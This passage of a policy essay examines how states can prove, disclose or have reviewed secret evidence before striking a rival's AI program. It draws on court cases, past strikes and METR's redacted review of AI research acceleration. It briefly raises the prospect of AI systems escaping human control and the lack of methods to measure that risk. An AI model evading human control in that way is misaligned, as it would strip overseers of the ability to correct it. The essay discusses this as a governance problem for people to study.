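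A government can reveal more evidence in a closed briefing than in public, though to fewer people. On 2 October 2001 an American official, Frank Taylor, privately briefed the NATO allies on al-Qaeda's responsibility for the attacks of 11 September. The secretary general, George Robertson, then announced that the facts were "clear and compelling", and the allies confirmed that the NATO treaty's promise of mutual defense applied. The allies had been eager to help and already trusted the Americans. Other countries had only Robertson's word until Britain published a document two days later, and that document carried a warning that it wasn't meant to be a case fit for a court.

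After somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, Britain combined several of these methods. It shared intelligence privately with allies, and more than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats. It also invited the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to take its own samples. The organization's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Its public summary left out the chemical's name and structure, which it gave only to member states in a confidential report. The organization didn't address who had used the poison, and Russia continued to deny responsibility.

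### Whether the law requires disclosure

Article 51 doesn't mention evidence, and the letters that states send the Security Council under it are usually short assertions. The fullest debate about a duty to disclose has been over cyberattacks, where the victim often knows who is responsible only because it has hacked the attacker.

The American and British governments deny that a state must reveal its evidence before it responds to a cyber operation. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said in November 2016 that international law imposes no such duty. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, took the same position in May 2018 and added that a victim need not always name the culprit in public. Their practical argument is that a duty to publish would favor the most skillful hackers, because finding a better-hidden attacker takes more secret methods, and the victim would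 lose more by revealing them.

The contrary argument begins with a 2015 report in which UN government experts, including Americans, Britons, Chinese and Russians, agreed that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful cyber acts. In such reports, "should" normally marks a recommendation, not a legal duty. The American law professor Kristen Eichensehr has proposed making it a duty, so that a state that publicly accused another of a cyberattack would have to give enough evidence for others to check the claim. Her call for states to create this rule is also a sign that it isn't yet law.

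The law of self-defense provides another argument for disclosure. The International Law Association's committee referred to "objectively verifiable indicators", and others can hardly verify indicators they aren't allowed to see. Webster's demand that Britain "show" its necessity also supports disclosure. But a state could meet both tests by showing its evidence privately to a court or the Security Council.

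Present law most likely requires a state to have sufficient evidence when it strikes and to be able to prove its case if someone with authority asks, but not to publish the proof. This offers the target little reassurance, since often no one with authority will ask. The American and British statements also concerned accusations that usually lead to sanctions, expulsions or criminal charges, most of which governments can reverse after a mistake. Because they can't reverse a bombing, the argument for some disclosure is stronger when a state uses force, even if the law does not yet require it.

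### Secret documents before the Court

If the case did reach the International Court of Justice, the attacker couldn't show its evidence to the judges alone. Under Article 43 of the Court's Statute, each side receives a copy of every document the other submits. The judges can close a hearing to the public, but they can't exclude the other state. Some national courts can exclude a party. In Britain, a judge can hear secret evidence while a security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded party, though the lawyer generally can't discuss the material with them. States have not given the International Court a similar procedure.

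A government that withholds evidence for its own claim risks failing to prove it. The problem is harder when one side holds a document the other wants. Article 49 allows the Court to ask for any document and to take "formal note" of a refusal, but it sets no consequence for refusing.

In *Corfu Channel*, the Court asked Britain for XCU, the naval orders under which its warships were sailing through the strait when they struck mines. Albania suspected that the voyage had been a show of force. Britain withheld the orders on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses wouldn't answer questions about them. The Court said it could not draw conclusions from the refusal that differed from what the actual events suggested. It looked at how the ships had behaved, including the position of their guns, and found the passage innocent without seeing the orders.

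Serbia withheld parts of its defense council minutes in Bosnia's genocide case, and the International Court of Justice declined to order it to produce them uncensored. The judges wrote that they had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that they might draw their own conclusions, but they never explained whether they had drawn any. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had the full minutes but had agreed to keep parts of them confidential, so its judges could read passages that the International Court's judges could not. The International Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the missing passages might well have helped answer the central questions, and that the Court should have demanded them or made Serbia bear the consequences of its refusal.

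Both cases could encourage a state accused of running a dangerous AI program to withhold its training records on grounds of national security. The judges might do no more than note the refusal. But the attacker has to prove its claims, so if it withholds the intercepted phone call, the Court will decide the case as if the call didn't exist.

The attacker could prepare for a later hearing by recording its evidence before the strike in a way that others can check afterwards. Software can reduce a file of any size to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single word. The attacker could publish the hash of its secret file on the day it acted and release the file years later, when the informant was safe. Anyone could then confirm that the attacker hadn't written the file after the strike. The file might still be wrong, but the judges wouldn't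 face a witness statement first written ten years after the event, as they did in *Oil Platforms*.

### Evidence that could teach others to build the system

A secret AI program makes the dilemma worse because much of the best evidence, such as test results, internal messages or a copy of the model, can come only from inside the laboratory. Few people have access to these, and the laboratory's computers may record who opened each file. Publishing one chart from an internal report could identify the informant or reveal that the attacker had broken into the network.

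The evidence itself may also be dangerous to disclose. To prove that its rival had found a much faster way to train AI, an attacker might have to explain the method, which other laboratories could then copy. If the attacker had stolen the model, the most convincing proof would be to let other governments test it, but that would give them access to a system the attacker had called too dangerous to exist. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem when Libya gave up its weapons program and handed over designs for a warhead, which the IAEA kept under seal.

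METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this problem. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let it investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. An attacker would have to answer a similar question about an intelligence recursion. METR's team saw internal data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and the company's forecasts, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

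Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. They also know that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

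The arrangement still let METR correct Anthropic. In August, the company had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer with the same access to the British files in 2002 could have noticed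 that the dossier on Iraq lacked the warnings in the classified assessments.

Some people didn't want to rely on METR's word alone. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the investigation but wanted Congress to obtain the full report. In Britain, Byrne, the chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked for it in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy might be a reason not to publish the report but didn't prevent the company from showing it to Parliament in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December.

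Their exchange resembles the nuclear dilemma, although the secrets belong to a company. For this reason, Carnegie and Carson extend their theory to commercial information in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Confidential disclosure to the committee would let more people see the evidence, but members of Parliament would still need experts to explain it.

The cryptographic findings that governments disclosed in December 2026 were even more secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. It named neither the systems nor the companies. The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre backed the claim. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying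 that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". He wouldn't say which algorithms it affected. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the American government first, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Whitehouse's confirmation is stronger evidence than a repetition of the American warning, because his agency has its own experts and he vouched for the discovery in public. But the agency had learned of the discovery through classified American channels, and he didn't say how anyone had checked it. The two companies' separate findings are better independent confirmation, if neither knew of the other's work. Outsiders have good reason to believe the weaknesses are real but almost no information about how serious they are.

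Cryptography is unusual in that a person can sometimes prove that an attack works without explaining it. A skeptic sets up the system with a new secret key, and the attacker recovers the key. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about earlier research, points out that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A method that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check. It may need a formal proof, and human experts still have to confirm that the proof addresses the right question.

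Some claims about an AI's abilities could be tested in the same way. A government could show that a stolen model solves problems that no public model can solve, without handing over the model. This would prove that the model exists, but not that it came from the rival's laboratory, since the accuser might have built it. There is no similar test for what a rival intends or for whether it will lose control of its AI.

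### A reviewer between rival states

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to cooperate. Anthropic gave METR its data and answered its questions, and White wrote that the company broadly agreed with the result. A state accused of hiding an AI program would probably give a reviewer nothing, so the reviewer would have only the accuser's file and couldn't ask the engineers what a chart meant.

A reviewer who read the file could still make checks that outsiders can't, such as whether three reports came from one engineer. Those checks would have exposed most of the flaws in the evidence for Iraq's mobile laboratories, but they couldn't have shown that the laboratories didn't exist. Someone reviewing an accusation against an AI program could likewise be much more confident in calling the case weak than in calling it right.

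The accuser would also have to give up some control over the review. If it chose which documents to show, even a careful reviewer could reach a false conclusion from genuine evidence. The reviewer would need to be able to ask for the rest of the file, including reports the accuser had rejected, and to say publicly if the accuser refused. METR's right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings is a good minimum. Without that right, an accuser could withhold important evidence and quote the reviewer's approval of the rest.

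Independence would be harder to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in or depend on the company they evaluate. A reviewer between the United States and China would have to be independent of both governments and their AI companies. Most people who can tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one have worked for one side or hope to. Each government could strike names from a list of experts from other countries, as parties to an arbitration sometimes do, but the experts left might be the least qualified.

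An independent reviewer's endorsement should carry more weight with outsiders, mostly because the reviewer is known to reject some accusations. Suppose an outsider thinks an accusation has a 20 percent chance of being true. If the reviewer would endorse 90 percent of true accusations and 30 percent of false ones, its endorsement should raise the outsider's estimate to about 43 percent. If the accuser picked a friendly reviewer that would endorse 95 percent of true accusations and 80 percent of false ones, the estimate should rise only to about 23 percent.

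The reviewers would also become targets. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and had probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. It believes they got no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses. A body that held one superpower's secrets about another's AI program would face much better-funded attackers. It would be safer to have the reviewers read the file in the accuser's building and leave without copies, though the accuser could then watch what they looked at. They would still remember what they had read, which matters if the file explains how to build the system.

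A deeper objection is that reviewers may not know what to measure. Cotra, who works at METR, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people have begun to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety before there is much to verify. Companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough to disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control. She wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop such methods. Nuclear inspectors can keep their evidence confidential partly because everyone agrees on what uranium particles indicate, but without similar agreement about AI, a secret review would often amount to the opinion of a few experts.

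The review might also take too long. METR's investigation took months, even with a willing host. A government that believed an intelligence recursion would be over in weeks wouldn't wait that long, so it would have to recruit the reviewers and agree on the rules before any crisis. A rival that expected to be falsely accused would have some reason to agree too, because a reviewer that could reject a bad case in private might spare it an attack.

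In the data center case, the reviewers could listen to the phone call without publishing it. They might report that the recording is genuine and that two people discuss an AI that can attack power grids. They might add that neither person gives a date and that one may be repeating a rumor. The attacker's source would be safe. Other governments would have better evidence that the program existed, but they would also learn that the call didn't support the claim about an attack within weeks, which must have rested on other evidence or none.

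## Who judges the evidence, before and after a strike

A government about to bomb a data center has no duty to consult independent reviewers, so its evidence will be judged by those who already judge claims of self-defense. Waxman recalls that Barack Obama's 2008 campaign would not rule out preventive force when American intelligence was "good and defensible", and he asks what that means. The answer depends largely on who the government has to defend its intelligence to, and whether they hear that defense before the strike.

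| Judge | When it usually acts | What it can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own lawyers | Before | Any file their superiors let them see | Their superiors can overrule or avoid them |
| Its legislature | Usually after | Briefings, documents and testimony | The leader's party may control it |
| Security Council | Usually after | Explanations and investigations | Five states have a veto |
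| International Court of Justice | Years after | Documents from both sides | Both states must consent |
| Other governments | Before, if the attacker needs their help | Evidence in return for help | Some attacks need no help |
| Inquiries | Months or years after | Whatever their founders allow | They can't undo a strike |

### Why most review comes afterwards

Normally, only the government's own lawyers can count on seeing the case before a strike, and they work for the people who want to act. Britain's attorney general asked for hard evidence against Iraq in 2003 and then accepted the prime minister's word. A lawyer can still help by asking the analysts directly how sure they are instead of relying on a minister's summary.

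Governments usually don't let outsiders judge the evidence before a strike because they want to preserve surprise. A rival that heard about the debate could move its chips or copy its model. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state to report the measures it has taken, but not those it is considering.

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but President Trump attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 without asking it, as the International Bar Association's *President Trump's war* recounts. Defense officials briefed congressional staff the next day. Within about a week both chambers had rejected, largely along party lines, resolutions that would have required him to get authorization to continue, according to The Contrarian's *What's Driving the Partisan Divide on Iran?*

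In *When Warning Loses to Permission*, published by Just Security, former CIA official Brian O'Neill describes another weakness. Congress gets a legal notice, a briefing on the operation and later damage reports, but no dependable record of what the intelligence agencies believed before the attack. He wants the agencies to supply one routinely, including their confidence levels, the gaps in their information and any dissents. Even if Congress received the record only on the day of the strike, nobody could revise it afterwards to look better.

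The Security Council can hear evidence beforehand if a government seeks its authorization. Otherwise it can investigate and condemn, if no permanent member objects. In 1981 it unanimously condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, and the United States pointed to the "absence of any evidence" that Iraq was planning an attack. The Council is much less useful when a permanent member is the attacker. On 10 March 2026 the United States held the Council's presidency, and Russia's delegate opened by accusing the Americans of abusing their powers, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). The same day, the American ambassador sent his Article 51 letter on the Iran war to the Council's president, who was from his own delegation.

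Iran probably couldn't bring this war to the International Court of Justice as it did the attacks on its oil platforms. The United States has since ended the 1955 treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction in that case, and it withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's authority in the 1980s. China and Russia don't accept that authority either. The General Assembly could ask for an advisory opinion, but the opinion wouldn't be binding, and the judges would struggle to establish secret facts without the two governments' help. As of mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on the operation, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026).

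Allies can refuse to help before a strike if the attacker needs their bases or airspace. Brian Finucane, who once helped draft American Article 51 letters, writes about the Iran war in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. He notes that Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. Such an ally can ask to see the intelligence before deciding. But a state that attacks by computer or from a submarine may not need its allies' permission.

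### What a channel between Washington and Beijing could do

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents. These could help before a strike by letting either government ask the other about a suspicious building or an unclaimed cyberattack. If a Chinese AI damaged an American network by accident, a prompt explanation might stop the United States from treating the damage as an attack.

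A question sent this way would also give the attacker a record of having complained about the target before striking it. The United States had no such record in *Oil Platforms*.

The channel can't make the other side tell the truth, though. A government would deny the accusation whether its program was dangerous or harmless, so its answer would be useful only if it had enough detail for spies to compare with what they already know. The other side may not answer at all. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

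Unless the two governments add inspections to the channel, each will also have to judge the other's answers for itself. The channel is therefore better suited to accidents, which both sides want to contain, than to accusations about a program that one side wants to hide.

### A soil sample from Sudan

On 7 August 1998, bombs at the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania killed 224 people. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles hit al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. The strike on the plant killed a night watchman. American officials said the plant was involved in making the nerve agent VX and had links to Osama bin Laden. Their main physical evidence was soil that an agent had collected near the plant. A laboratory had found EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX, in the soil. The officials described this result but kept most of the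 supporting intelligence secret.

The case soon weakened. Officials had suggested that the plant sold no medicines, but it made a large share of Sudan's. They also hadn't known that its owner was Salah Idris, a businessman who had bought it only months earlier. The US Treasury froze his American bank accounts, but after he sued, it released the money in 1999 instead of defending its suspicions in court. Chemists working for him found no EMPTA at the site. That same year, the New York Times reported that some American analysts had doubted the case against the plant.

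None of this proves that the plant was innocent. Idris was paying the chemists, and the explosion or the rain might have removed traces. Senior Clinton administration officials still defended the strike years later. But a positive test on a soil sample from one agent could have ordinary explanations, such as contamination or a mislabeled jar, and a second sample collected by someone else would have ruled out some of them.

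Sudan asked the Security Council to send a fact-finding mission to the ruins of the al-Shifa factory. The United States opposed the request, and the Council never sent one. Sudan's request is itself some evidence in its favor, because a government that had been making nerve agent there would have had more reason to fear visiting chemists. The American opposition is harder to interpret, since officials may have been protecting their informant.

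### A reactor in Syria

The evidence was much better for the building that Israel bombed near al Kibar, Syria, in 2007. Israel didn't publicly admit to the attack until 2018, but American officials identified the building as a reactor in April 2008, seven months after the strike. They released photographs from inside it and pointed out how closely it resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. They had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, partly because they hadn't found a plant for separating the plutonium. They made no case that a Syrian attack was imminent.

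Israel and the United States could have told the IAEA about the building before the bombing, while inspectors could still examine it. ElBaradei, who still led the agency, complained that the bombing had undermined "the due process of verification". By the time his inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up another building. Syria allowed them one visit, said the destroyed building had been an ordinary military one, and blamed Israeli munitions for the uranium particles the inspectors found.

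The agency thought that explanation unlikely. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. In 2025 the agency reported finding uranium particles at a related site as well.

How an accused government behaves after a strike should count as some evidence. Sudan invited inspectors and Syria mostly kept them out, which fits the rest of the evidence in each case. But an outside agency took almost four years to reach its conclusion about Syria, even with photographs of the interior and a physical material it knew how to recognize.

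### The claims about Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could otherwise produce a nuclear weapon within a year, or even "within a few months". The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike* contrasts this with the view of American intelligence and most outside experts that Iran hadn't decided to build one. The two are compatible because Netanyahu was describing what Iran could do. Inspectors had good evidence of that capability. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and the day before the attack the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its obligations. The evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb was much weaker.

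The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Dorothy Shea told the Council in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025) that the aim was to stop Iran from "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon". She did not estimate when Iran might have done so. She inferred Iran's intentions mainly from its record of violence, which she said left no basis for believing that its program was peaceful.

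After the first attack on Iran's nuclear program, Trump announced "total obliteration". Just Security's *Why War?* contrasts this with a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had low confidence in its own findings. The Bulwark reported that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the damage "severe" but not "total" and warned that enrichment could resume within months. The dispute mattered again eight months later, because greater success in the first attack made it harder to explain why Iran's nuclear program required a second.

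On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war began, the White House issued a statement, quoted by Zeale, describing a campaign against an "imminent nuclear threat". Three days later, Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. But Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, wrote in testimony to a Senate committee that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment program and that there had been "no efforts" since to rebuild it. Hall and Schneid (2026), in *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*, report that she left this passage out of her spoken testimony and said she had been short of time.

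In the version she read out, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), Gabbard said that before the war Iran had been "trying to recover" from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure and was refusing inspectors access to key sites. She also told the senators that Iran still intended to rebuild. CIA director John Ratcliffe went further and said that Iran was continuing its nuclear and missile development, according to Jewish Insider (2026). These accounts can be partly reconciled, since a country might repair its laboratories without replacing its centrifuges, but none of them supports the two-week figure.

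Grossi said on 3 March that his agency had "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb". That counts against the claim, but less than it would have if his inspectors had been able to visit the sites.

Trump had also said that Iran would soon have a missile able to reach the United States. *Pentagon tells Congress no sign that Iran was going to attack US* (Stewart and Pamuk, 2026) cites sources who said that intelligence reports didn't support this claim. Gabbard testified that Iran had technology it could use to begin developing such a missile before 2035, if it chose to.

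The remaining claim was that Iran was about to attack American forces. Officials told reporters on 28 February that there were signs it might strike first. In closed briefings the next day, they acknowledged to congressional staff that no intelligence suggested this, Stewart and Pamuk report. They still called Iran's missiles and allied militias an imminent threat. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, then offered a different explanation. He said the administration expected somebody to attack Iran and knew that Iran would then "immediately come after us", according to *US Struck Iran Based on Intel on Israel Attack Plans, Officials Say* (Caldwell, 2026).

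Rubio may well have been right that Iran would retaliate if attacked, but so would nearly any armed state. Evidence that a country would retaliate if someone bombed its data centers doesn't show that it is about to start a war.

When a senator asked Gabbard whether the intelligence agencies had found an imminent nuclear threat, she replied that only the president could determine what was imminent. She had a point, because calling a threat imminent takes a judgment about law and risk as well as facts. The agencies can still report whether anyone has ordered an attack and how long a weapon would take to build. But if only the president may decide whether those facts make a threat imminent, the requirement of imminence can't restrain the president.

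### The letter of March 2026

The formal American case to the Council is the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). Michael Waltz, the ambassador, signed it ten days after the attack began. The American letter of October 1987 had gone out on the day of the strike and blamed Iran for a particular missile. Waltz alleged far more, but much less specifically:

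- Iran and its allied groups had attacked Americans repeatedly since 1979, including more than 100 times between 2021 and 2024.
- Iran was also fighting Israel, which the United States was helping to defend.
- Since June 2025 Iran had "massively expanded" its production of ballistic missiles, to shield its efforts to rebuild its nuclear program.
- The United States had tried diplomacy again, and Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith.

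He attached no photographs, test results or intelligence summaries. He referred readers to earlier American letters for the attacks of 2021 to 2024, but gave no figures for the missile factories and named no site for the nuclear work. He didn't repeat the claim that Iran was two weeks from a bomb or identify an attack that Iran was about to launch. His claim that Iran was trying to rebuild its nuclear program was hard to reconcile with Gabbard's written testimony eight days later, although Ratcliffe's testimony supported it.

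Thin evidence is normal in such letters. The larger problem is that most of the facts Waltz alleged wouldn't establish an armed attack in progress or about to begin, even if they were true. Finucane makes this criticism in detail. Waltz didn't say which Iranian attack on Israel justified the war, or explain why the law should treat attacks by Hamas and other groups as Iran's own. The 1979 hostage crisis ended with an agreement, and the United States didn't rely on the crisis even when it was fighting Iran in the 1980s. Finucane also doubts that diplomacy had failed. Shortly before the attack, Omani mediators had said that technical talks would continue the following week.

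Waltz had called the operation the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". Finucane argues that this confuses the rules for fighting a war with the rules for starting one. He points out that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that didn't make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

The administration gave its full answer on 21 April in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a statement by the US State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein. The department posted it on its website but didn't send it to the media, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades* (2026).

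Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that Iran's attacks had already started a conflict, under way since June 2025 at the latest. In his view, the ceasefire that month was only a pause for negotiations, during which all sides kept planning to fight, so it lacked the stability that marks the end of a war. He also argued that a state in a continuing war need not show again before each operation that force is necessary and proportionate. He added that this operation would pass those tests anyway, because of the scale of the threat and Iran's long record of attacks.

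He gave more facts than Waltz had, including the deaths of 241 American service members in Lebanon in 1983 and at least 600 in Iraq. He also described Iran's missile and drone attacks on Israel in April and October 2024, which are the most likely to count as armed attacks by Iran itself.

Finucane replied in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*. Both of Iran's attacks in 2024 had followed Israeli ones, he wrote, and Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025. Trump had announced the "Official END" of that month's war, and the State Department later listed it among the wars he had ended. Finucane also objected to how Rubinstein used a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of Rubinstein's predecessors. Egan had said that a state fighting an armed group needn't show again that an attack is imminent, but he hadn't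 said that it could stop asking whether force was necessary.

Finucane's argument is stronger, mainly because the administration itself had announced that the war was over. Rubinstein's theory would also greatly reduce what an attacker has to prove. The attacker would need to show only one past attack and a shaky truce, and could then strike whenever it chose, without any evidence of what the other side was about to do. Rivals that had been sabotaging each other's AI projects for years might both claim to be in such a conflict.

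Part of Rubinstein's statement could apply almost unchanged to a hidden AI program. He argued that any test of imminence should take account of how destructive the weapon is and whether there will be another chance to stop it. He added that developing such weapons in secret "magnifies the potential danger", because other states may not find out in time. That fear is reasonable, but secrecy also leaves the attacker with less evidence, so Rubinstein's approach would relax the test most in the cases where a mistake is most likely.

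### Bad analysis or a bad decision

O'Neill argues that the Iran war wasn't an intelligence failure. By his account, the agencies assessed Iran's forces properly, warned that Iran could disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and gave Trump reasons for caution. In early February Netanyahu told Trump that a quick campaign could shatter Iran's military and perhaps bring down its government. Ratcliffe reportedly called regime change "farcical", but Trump attacked anyway. O'Neill calls this "permission capture", in which a leader receives good intelligence but follows the people who make action sound easy. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* likewise reports that the CIA had warned, weeks before the strikes, that hardliners might replace Iran's supreme leader if he were killed.

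Middle East Forum's *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War* takes the opposite view. Iran fired two missiles toward Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, which suggested that U.S. estimates of the missiles' range were wrong by as much as 50 percent. American intelligence agencies also failed to predict that Iran would hit industrial sites in Qatar and Oman.

Both could be right, because agencies can misjudge a missile's range and still be right that an easy victory is unlikely. O'Neill relies partly on news reports of private meetings, whose participants had reasons to make themselves look wise. Most of the warnings he describes were about what would happen if the United States attacked, not whether Iran was about to attack. On that question, the better evidence for his view is the gap between what officials told the public and what they told Congress in private.

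An inquiry could compare the original assessments with the public claims, as the Iraq inquiries did. In August 2026, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman called in Just Security for Congress to create a bipartisan Iran War Commission. It would examine the intelligence that decision-makers had before 28 February, what they ignored or discounted, and how they justified the war legally. Bridgeman and Goodman want it to have the power to compel testimony, which the commission on the war in Afghanistan lacks. They think the threat of using this power is often enough, since earlier commissions rarely had to use it.

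Two features of the proposal could limit the commission's authority. Bridgeman and Goodman already call the decision "catastrophic" and the process that led to it "flawed", so the war's supporters might reject a commission that follows their proposal. They also want it to avoid looking far into the past. That would keep the work manageable, but Rubinstein's defense depends on a conflict he traces back years before 2026, and the commission couldn't properly test that defense without examining those years.

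### When the attacker was honestly wrong

A state could sincerely and carefully conclude that a data center was running a threatening AI program, attack it, and then learn that it had run an ordinary cloud service. The standard rules on when states are responsible for wrongful acts, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, don't excuse honest mistakes. They list six circumstances that can excuse a state, including consent, self-defense and events beyond its control. In its commentary on countermeasures, which are peaceful but otherwise unlawful responses to another state's breach, the commission wrote that a state relying on its own assessment does so at its own risk. The rule for bombing should presumably be at least as strict.

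The attacker could argue that self-defense is on the list and that it reasonably believed it was defending itself, but the *Oil Platforms* judgment leaves little room for that argument. The law is more lenient toward individuals. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a mistake of fact can clear a person if it meant they lacked the intent the crime requires. So a minister might be innocent of any crime even if her country still owed compensation.

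Powerful states tend to pay for their mistakes without admitting they broke the law. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million but accepted no legal liability. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA picked the wrong building. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and families and $28 million for the damage. China didn't accept that the bombing was a mistake, and many Chinese people still believe it was deliberate. An American strike on the wrong Chinese data center would probably meet the same disbelief.

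Others have received nothing. Idris's company sued over the Al-Shifa plant, but in 2010 an American appeals court dismissed the case, ruling that judges couldn't review the president's decision to target the plant. The Security Council considered Iraq entitled to redress for Osirak, but Israel never paid. After the June 2025 attacks, Iran's Mission to the United Nations reserved the right to seek compensation, but Iran has no obvious court in which to claim it.

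States are sometimes forced to pay compensation. Iraq paid $52.4 billion for invading Kuwait because it had lost the war and the Security Council could take a share of its oil revenue. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Congo $325 million, which it could do because both countries had accepted its jurisdiction. An attacker could similarly promise, on the day of the strike, to let a tribunal decide whether the strike was wrong and what the attacker owed. A government that was almost certain about its target would risk little by promising this, so if it refused, other states could reasonably ask why.

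The tribunal would still need evidence, and the strike might have destroyed it. Before June 2025, inspectors regularly measured Iran's enriched uranium. The International Bar Association notes that the bombing buried some of it under rubble, and Iran then kept inspectors away from key sites. When the United States considered attacking again, inspectors knew less about Iran's uranium than before the first attack.

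An AI program would be harder to reconstruct, because computer records don't leave particles in the soil. If the attacker had already broken into the data center's network, it could copy the logs before the strike, though the rival would call them forgeries. The attacker could also cut off the electricity instead of bombing the building. That would leave the servers for inspectors to examine, but the rival could wipe them first or find another source of power.
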